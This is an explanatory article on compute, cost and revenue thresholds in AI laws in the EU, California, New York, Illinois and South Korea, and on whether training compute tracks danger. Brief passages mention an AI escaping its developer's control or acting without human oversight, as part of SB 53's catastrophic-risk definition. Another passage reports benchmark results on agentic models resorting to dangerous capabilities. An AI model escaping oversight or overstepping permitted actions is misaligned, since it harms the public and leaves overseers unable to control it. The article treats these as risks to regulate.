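# Compute, data and cost thresholds in AI regulation: whether they track danger and what they do to competition

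## What the thresholds are and what they are meant to do

Several laws on advanced artificial intelligence apply only to models or companies above a numerical threshold. Most of them base the threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some add a second threshold, based on training cost or the developer's yearly revenue. The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois all have such thresholds in law. Developers above the threshold must typically publish a safety plan, test their models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents, while smaller developers are usually exempt.

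Legislators are concerned with harms that are rare and very large. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. Nobody can measure that risk directly before a model exists, and measuring it afterwards is slow and uncertain, so legislators use compute as a proxy because it is easy to measure.

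In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give the usual case for using compute. More compute has historically meant more capable models. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so the rules fall on firms with money. The researchers propose a fairly modest use for the threshold, which is to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny. They caution against expecting a fixed number to mark a fixed level of ability over time.

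California's legislature also wanted to follow the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Any such threshold therefore raises two questions. The first is whether it identifies dangerous models or misses them (false negatives) and catches harmless ones (false positives). The second is how it affects competition and the effort developers put into safety, given that some firms must bear the cost of compliance and their rivals need not.

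### Counting operations

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The training text comes in tokens, pieces of about the length of a short word. For each token the computer multiplies every parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, so each parameter costs two operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter ought to change, which takes roughly twice as much work, or four more operations. Adding the two gives the standard rule of thumb:

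C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Training compute is a count of these operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, falls under the EU's strictest tier for general-purpose models but outside California's SB 53. Meta released it in 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well short of California's 10^26. To reach California's threshold with a model of this size, Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion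 tokens.

The formula is rough. It assumes that every parameter is used for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those N should include only the active ones. It also describes a single training run over a fixed body of text, and fits less well when the model generates its own training data during the run. Erben and colleagues also describe a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed actually used and the running time. They recommend that developers report both figures, since a large gap between them would suggest an error or a false declaration. No standard method yet covers every type of model.

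Thresholds also differ in which operations they count. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, often on reasoning tasks) or other material modification. The EU's test is looser. A recital to its AI Act refers to activities "intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment", which could include producing artificial training data with another model. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that contributes directly to the deployed model's parameters, with listed exceptions. These differences can affect whether a model is covered only when its compute is close to the threshold.

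### From operations to dollars

Converting compute into money requires knowing how fast a chip runs, how much of that speed training uses, and what an hour on the chip costs. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak. During training it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so assume it averages 40 percent of that peak, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. The costs for the other compute thresholds scale in proportion.

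| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $140,000 | $70,000 |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $14 million | $7 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 26 million | $53 million | $26 million |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million | $70 million |

These assumptions are round numbers, and the right-hand column shows roughly how much the results depend on them. The cost of training depends on the price per operation, which halves if a chip's rent falls from $2 to $1 an hour, or if a chip three times as fast rents for $3 an hour. As that price falls, smaller firms can afford to reach a fixed compute threshold, but developers can train larger models before crossing a fixed dollar threshold. On the same assumptions, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations at $2 an hour and 1.4 × 10^26 at $1.

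The two effects combine in laws that set both conditions. SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At $2 a chip-hour, any model that meets the first condition also meets the second, so the dollar test has no effect. Once the price drops below about $1.44, a run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million, and the dollar test determines which models are covered. The further the price falls, the more compute a model must use to be covered.

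A cost threshold also needs a definition of cost. The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted only the compute for the final training run, valued at average published US cloud prices on the day training began. That rule treated firms the same whether they owned or rented their chips, and it left out salaries, data and failed experiments. The omitted costs can be large. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million to train, although total spending on its development seems to have been much higher.

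### The lines in law

The 10^26 threshold entered US policy with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and CSIS finds that most state bills still use it as their reference point. The EU settled on a threshold one-tenth as high at about the same time. The table lists the main thresholds now in law and two that governments have withdrawn or vetoed.

| Law | Line | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
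|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP: presumption of high-impact capabilities, hence systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the line, using the criteria in Annex XIII | Notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026; no change to the number known |
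| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video. A firm that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute | Technical documentation and a copyright policy | In use as guidance |
| California SB 53 | Model: more than 10^26 FLOP. Company: more than $500 million annual revenue | Model: transparency and incident reports. Company: also a safety framework and risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |
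| New York RAISE Act | Same two lines as California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports; large developers also register and pay fees | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same two lines as California | Much as in New York, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
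| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | Risk assessment and mitigation over the system's life, and a risk-management system | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
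| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in compute cost | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training, yearly audit, incident reports within 72 hours | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |

The EU's threshold works differently from the American ones. SB 53 makes 10^26 part of its definition, so a model trained with less compute is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (text at ai-act-law.eu), crossing 10^25 creates only a presumption, and a provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model trained with less compute. Annex XIII lists the criteria for doing so, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, test results and the number of users. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents adds that a model's autonomy and use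 of tools can be decisive. The EU can therefore regulate a small but dangerous model if officials notice it in time.

The one-third rule concerns firms that build on somebody else's model. A company that retrained Llama 3.1 405B would become a provider in its own right after using about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost around $18 million at $2 a chip-hour. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so the companies doing it fall outside the rule.

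Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

The EU's threshold is very likely still 10^25. The Commission can amend it by delegated act, without passing a new law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on local firms. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 because the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In the United States, the dispute is instead over lowering the threshold to 10^25. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that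 the Commission had still made no commitment. The EU amended the AI Act the following month, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, describes the amendment as a response to missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. There has been no public sign of a delegated act on the threshold since that amendment.

State AI laws in the US have become more alike. New York's legislature first passed a law with compute and cost thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's definitions almost word for word. Illinois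 followed on 6 July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a developer covered by the California or New York law will almost certainly be covered by the Illinois law too, if it operates in Illinois.

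### Lines on the model and lines on the company

Compute, data and training cost describe a model, whereas revenue describes a company and has no direct connection with what any particular model can do. The three state laws use both kinds of threshold and attach different duties to each.

Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering its intended uses, its restrictions and a few other basic facts. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar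 year. Only large frontier developers have the costlier duties, which are to write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers still have duties under the statute's text, although CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers above the revenue line.

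A start-up with $200 million in revenue could train the world's most capable model without having to publish a safety framework. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the statute. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, a fast-growing start-up may sell a frontier model for months before the heavier duties begin. The clause on affiliates closes one gap by counting a small laboratory as large if a large corporation controls it.

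In New York, the revenue threshold also determines which developers can be fined. The RAISE Act imposes its reporting duties on all frontier developers, but the clause that lets the attorney general seek civil penalties covers only large ones, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident faces no fine under that clause. The penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Accredited universities in the state are exempt for academic research, whatever the size of the model.

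Lawmakers can also measure a company by its spending, as the first version of the RAISE Act did. It defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that this test could have covered different companies from California's revenue test. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell would count as large under a spending test but not under a revenue test. According to CSIS, a pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would apply to models that cost more than $5 million in compute if their developer had spent $100 million on models over the previous 12 months. This combination seems designed to cover less expensive models from developers that spend heavily.

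Data has the smallest role of the four. None of the laws in the table sets a threshold in training tokens. Executive Order 14110 came closest, with a compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such a model might help design a pathogen even if it was trained with so little compute that a chatbot would be harmless. Annex XIII of the EU Act lists the size and quality of the data set among the factors the Commission should consider, but gives no figure. Otherwise data enters only through the formula for compute, as the D that multiplies the number of parameters.

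### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, a year apart. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to adopt a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down completely. It would also have required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum lists these among the provisions that SB 53 left out or softened. SB 53 focuses on what developers disclose when they release a model, and allows 15 days for most incident reports.

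The maximum fines also fell. Under SB 1047 they could reach 10 percent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a run of 10^26 operations costing $140 million, those maximums would be $14 million and $42 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, less than one percent of the cost of the same run.

The threshold was a major part of Governor Gavin Newsom's reason for vetoing SB 1047. He argued that by concentrating on the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not meet that objection. It kept the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, dropped the $100 million test and added the revenue test, so its main duties reach only large companies with very large models.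 An early draft would have let the attorney general redefine who is covered, but the final text leaves that to the legislature, advised by a state department that must review the definitions every year. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

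## Theory: why training compute might or might not indicate danger

Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. The argument for compute thresholds is that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error gives it more general ability, and more general ability gives it, or whoever uses it, more capacity for harm. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds but accepts that all three correlations are imperfect and that compute is therefore "a very crude proxy for risk".

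Training compute may account for little of the variation in harm even if no single step between them looks especially weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that compute correlates with prediction error at 0.9, prediction error with ability at 0.7, and ability with harm at 0.6, ignoring the signs. If each quantity depends only on the one before it, and linearly, the correlation between compute and harm is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.38. Compute would then account for about 14 percent of the variation in harm.

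### Compute and prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its error on that token is −ln p, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as p shrinks. The average error over text the model has not seen before is its test loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that test loss falls with compute along a power law:

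L = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The exponent α is about 0.050, according to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026). By this formula, a tenfold increase in compute, which is the gap between the EU's threshold and California's, multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, and so reduces the loss by about 11 percent. For a model with a loss of 2, that would raise the probability it typically assigns to the right token from 13.5 percent to about 17 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

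The loss also depends on how a developer divides compute between parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated that the compute used to train an earlier model, Gopher, would have produced a lower loss in a model a quarter of the size trained on four times as many tokens. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, to check. Their rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so a developer following the rule reaches 10^25 operations with about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens, and 10^26 with about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Dividing the same compute differently gives a higher loss, but many developers accept this because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run.

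Researchers have measured the link between training compute and test loss more thoroughly than any other step in the argument. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes test loss as falling smoothly and predictably as compute, data and parameters increase. Hooker (2024) is more cautious in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, noting that many published scaling laws rest on fewer than 100 models and that some results have been hard to replicate under slightly different assumptions.

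### Prediction error and ability

Legislators care about what a model can do, not its test loss, and the evidence on how well loss predicts capabilities is mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) pooled existing data on how well loss in small models predicts the performance of larger ones on particular tasks. A simple linear trend fitted closely in only 39 percent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Scores on broad tests are easier to predict. According to *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), Owen (2024) found that scores on two large collections of tasks follow a predictable S-shaped curve.

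Some abilities seem to arrive suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Critics reply that the scoring method produces the jump. Suppose a sum takes ten tokens to answer and only a fully correct answer counts. If a model's accuracy on each token climbs from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, its share of correct answers rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent. The underlying improvement is gradual, but the all-or-nothing score may still be the relevant one for regulators, because a ten-step cyberattack also fails if any step fails.

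*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues which found that loss corresponds closely to ability across changes in model size and architecture, as long as the training data stays the same. But a threshold applies to developers who use different data, much of it secret, so it has to rely on this correspondence where researchers have least reason to expect it.

### Ability and harm

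*Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' general ability, and the compute used to train them, with their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In all three fields, scores rose strongly with both ability and compute. This is the best direct support for using compute as a proxy for danger, although being able to answer questions about pathogens falls far short of being able to make one.

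Having a dangerous ability is different from being inclined to use it. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models acting as agents resorted to dangerous capabilities, and compared the results with a popular ranking of general quality. More capable models were hardly any more or less inclined to use dangerous capabilities. The correlation between quality and safety was about 0.10, which means that quality accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in safety.

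Harm also depends on people, in ways that training compute does not measure. Heim and Koessler list several factors: how many malicious actors there are and what they can do, whether a given ability helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. The last step of the argument, that higher scores on dangerous tasks lead to more deaths or destroyed property, is therefore an assumption. It is reasonable, since a model that cannot help with a weapon cannot add much to the risk of one, but nobody has measured this link.

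### A first filter and the objections to it

Because the connection is so loose, Heim and Koessler rest much of their case on practical advantages: developers know the compute figure in advance, outsiders can check it, and raising it costs money. Knowing the figure early also lets a developer protect the model from theft during training. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold, without improving its methods, ends up with a weaker model. A threshold based on test scores would be easier to evade, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the test.

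They conclude that compute works as a first filter but should not determine a developer's final obligations. Crossing the threshold should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. Any precautions taken in the meantime should be removable. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which platforms must assess their risks. They add that the threshold should be higher when the duties are stricter.

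Hooker, who then headed the research arm of the model developer Cohere, calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) reduces the argument to two claims, that compute differs from capability and that capability differs from risk. Cohere has a commercial interest in how regulators choose models for scrutiny, but its claims should be judged on the evidence.

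Part of that evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Hooker points out that Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters, and that the best score among models under 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard rose from 39 to 77 percent in two years. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after Newsom's veto, replies that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Both claims can be true, because Hooker's comparisons use parameters, which are only one of the two factors in training compute, and often set a new model against an older one. The comparisons show that a fixed amount of compute produces better models each year, which is a serious problem for a fixed threshold, but not that the leading models of a given year take little compute to train.

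Better data and new architectures also make models more capable without more training compute. Hooker expects the next large gain in efficiency to need an entirely different architecture, which could make any existing threshold irrelevant. Heim and Koessler reply that such improvements usually come gradually, leaving time to update the threshold, and that a developer who benefits from them has not evaded the law. The second point answers the charge of evasion, but a dangerous model below the threshold would still be outside the law until someone lowered the threshold. Both sides are forecasting whether change will stay gradual.

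Post-training techniques, applied after the main training run, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower than it would otherwise be, as a buffer against future techniques, and doubt that such gains will let a model skip several generations. A 20-fold gain would already exceed that buffer. It would make a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold, perform like one trained with 10^26.

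Hooker also points out that two models trained with equal compute would fall on the same side of a threshold even if only one had had safety training. Nor does a threshold account for whether a developer has connected a model to search engines, software tools or other models, any of which can make the whole system more dangerous. Using the threshold as a first filter answers the first objection fairly well, since testing would separate the two models, and the EU lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The objection about tools is harder to answer, because a model below the threshold would not be selected for testing even if it became dangerous when combined with other software.

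Finally, Hooker objects that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26, and that in mid-2024 no deployed model met the American threshold. Heim and Koessler regard the lack of such models as a sign of precaution, because the abilities of models larger than any yet built are the hardest to foresee. This may justify setting a threshold just above the largest existing models, but it gives no reason to keep the threshold there after developers have passed it.

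### Compute spent on answers

Heim and Koessler wrote in the summer of 2024, just before OpenAI announced o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning at length first. Developers and users could now make a model more capable by using more inference compute, the operations used to run a finished model. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could undermine the whole approach of regulating by training compute.

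Under Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a 10^0.7-fold (roughly fivefold) increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would therefore perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or 10^26.8, operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The underlying studies put the exponent anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so the result could lie between 10^26 and 10^28. With an exponent of 0.7, the 10^24 model would need about 27 times the usual inference compute to match a model at the EU's threshold, and about 720 times to match one at California's.

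A single answer of this kind can be cheap. By Hoffmann's rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations has about 91 billion parameters, and producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. With 10,000 times the inference compute, an answer that normally takes 1,000 tokens would take 10 million, which requires 1.8 × 10^18 operations. That would cost about $2.50 on the chip assumed earlier, at $2 an hour. The true cost would be several times higher, because chips work less efficiently when producing text than in training, but still trivial for somebody who wants one dangerous answer. Serving millions of customers this way, however, would be expensive.

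Many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference compute adds nothing, and raising the plateau takes research. The gains from inference compute are largest on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and on work that takes people a long time. Cyberattacks seem to fit that description better than tasks such as persuasion.

Thresholds could also count inference compute, but whoever runs the model chooses that amount for each task, whereas training compute is fixed once training ends. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, and if its weights were open, the developer would not know when this happened. Ord describes the existing rules as regulating dangerous objects, and a combined threshold would instead regulate dangerous uses. Its duties would have to fall on users or on the companies that rent them chips,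 and a regulator would have to monitor millions of uses instead of a handful of training runs.

As one compromise, Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This again attaches the duty to the model, but makes the boundary vaguer. Transformer would consider counting reinforcement learning or inference, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold, though it calls the last option "a bit of a fudge".

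Developers can also spend inference compute during training. In one form of distillation, a strong model (the teacher) works at length on hard problems, and developers train another model (the student) on the best solutions so that it learns to reach them with less reasoning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation can keep a capable model below a threshold, since the student may need far less compute than its teacher. The EU's broader count of training compute may include some of the compute used by the teacher.

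### The threshold as a screening test

Doctors judge a screening test by the illnesses it misses and the healthy people it alarms, and a compute threshold is open to the same kind of scrutiny. Suppose that developers release 100 models in a year and that 10 of them are dangerous. Regulators do not know which. They can choose between a low threshold and a high one, with these invented results:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
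|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold | 40 | 12 |
| Dangerous models caught | 9 | 6 |
| Dangerous models missed (false negatives) | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless models caught (false positives) | 31 | 6 |
| Share of dangerous models caught | 90% | 60% |
| Share of caught models that are dangerous | 22.5% | 50% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 3 more dangerous models and puts 28 more models under the law. This is worthwhile if catching one dangerous model prevents harm worth more than 28/3, or about 9.3, times the cost of the duties for one model.

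Suppose each dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and the duties halve that chance. Catching one then prevents $5 million of expected harm. If the duties amount to a $100,000 report per model, the low threshold has a net benefit of $41 million ($45 million in benefits minus $4 million in costs), and the high one $28.8 million ($30 million minus $1.2 million). If the duties cost $2 million per model, the low threshold has a net loss of $35 million, while the high one has a net benefit of $6 million. But if the possible damage is $10 billion, the low threshold has the larger net benefit even with the $2 million duties.

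The example supports Heim and Koessler's advice to pair stricter duties with a higher threshold, but only if the estimate of harm is held fixed, and that estimate is the least certain number in the example. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article, accepts a compute threshold as a way to get the largest developers to talk to the government, but predicts that one would be ineffective for rules that impose real costs.

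A two-stage system can do better than either. The low threshold triggers only a $100,000 test, and the $2 million duties apply only to models that fail it. If the test is perfect, testing costs $4 million and the duties on the nine dangerous models cost $18 million, against $45 million in benefits, a gain of $23 million. Testing all 100 models would find the tenth dangerous one but gain only $20 million, because the other 60 tests cost more than that discovery is worth. Transformer makes the same argument against abolishing thresholds: somebody would have to pay for thousands of tests on models that almost certainly pose no danger, and start-ups could least afford it.

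A compute threshold will misclassify some models. Later testing can show that a model above the threshold is harmless, but a dangerous model below it will not be tested unless officials can designate it individually, as they can in the EU. As a first filter, the threshold should therefore err towards catching too many models.

### Who reaches an ability first, and who follows

The example covers only one year. Researchers have measured how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls over time, and chips also become cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two consequences. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets more performance for the same money.

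In one simple model, the price of hardware determines how many operations an investment buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how much performance those operations yield. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better over time, so the same investment yields more performance. Suppose a dangerous ability appears once performance passes a certain level. A large investor reaches that level first. Some time later a medium-sized company can afford to reach it, and eventually an individual can, but by then the large investor has moved on to abilities nobody else has. The gap widens if leaders also increase their spending faster than others or keep their best methods secret.

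This supports watching the largest training runs, since most new dangers should appear there first. The argument has exceptions. Developers behind the leader catch up on tasks where improvement beyond a certain point is useless. Some specialised models need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. And if a leader publishes its model's parameters, or someone steals them, others gain the ability at once without having to train a model.

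How this affects a threshold depends on whether the threshold moves. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year. Suppose also that the largest training run uses 10^27 operations today and grows fourfold a year, roughly the historical rate. The table shows the situation three years later, when the ability takes 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

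| Type of threshold | Level today | Level after three years | Is the ability still covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | 10^26 | No, a model needs only 1/27 of the threshold |
| One-tenth of the largest run | 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^27 | No, a model needs only about 1/1,700 of the threshold |
| Lowered as efficiency improves | 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 | Yes |

A fixed threshold becomes both too narrow and too broad. It misses newer models that have the original ability but were trained with less compute, and more developers cross it as prices fall and budgets grow. A threshold that rises with the frontier keeps the number of regulated developers small and is well suited to catching new dangers, but it soon stops catching old ones. That may be acceptable if society has prepared for them by then. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers report dangerous abilities early and that defenders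 use the strongest models to find weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this will work everywhere, particularly in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

Lowering the threshold keeps models with this ability covered, but in this example a covered training run would soon cost about $5 million, which many start-ups and some universities could afford. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. If defences improve, the threshold could fall more slowly, or rise.

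A threshold in training data would drift in the same way. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) first distinguished access from performance for data. As methods improve, a given level of performance takes less data, and a given amount of data yields more performance. A threshold in dollars would drift faster than one in operations, because cheaper chips and better algorithms both reduce the cost of reaching a given ability.

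The EU's AI Act provides grounds for both lowering and raising its compute threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Algorithmic improvements would justify lowering it. Heim and Koessler point out that better hardware lets more firms afford a given number of operations without changing what those operations can achieve, which is an argument for raising it. The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving standard, under which the threshold would have to rise with the frontier.

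## Measurements: how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

How long a fixed threshold stays useful depends on how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Researchers measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old training method needs 10^24 operations to reach some test score and a new one needs 2 × 10^23, the new method has a gain of 5. If that improvement took two years, the compute needed halved about every ten months.

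Researchers measure the gain in two main ways. They can collect published models and fit a statistical relationship between performance, compute and release date. This covers large commercial models, but those models differ in many ways at once. They can also train models themselves, remove one innovation at a time, and see how much more compute it takes to reach the same score. This isolates the effect of each innovation, but only in models small enough for a research group to afford.

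Hernandez and Brown made an early measurement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by retraining public image classifiers. The compute needed to match the best classifier of 2012 fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 15 months.

### The 2024 estimate for language models

The most widely cited figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 that had been scored on predicting standard English texts, mostly Wikipedia articles. They took Hoffmann's scaling law, in which loss falls as parameters and data increase, and let each parameter and each token count for more with every passing year:

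L = A / (N e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before. Y is the publication date and Y₀ a base year. A, B, α and β describe how the loss falls with scale, while a and b describe how fast methods improve. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

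The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. At the central rate, the total gain over roughly a decade is about 22,000-fold.

The data don't directly show a gain that large. Developers usually adopted better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho concedes that this assumption is clearly false and cites Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. The 2024 paper says its results are not compelling evidence that anyone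 can train a tiny model to match a much larger one.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the factor of 22,000 came from. They started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The Transformer with all its modern components needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for innovations the team had not tested brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

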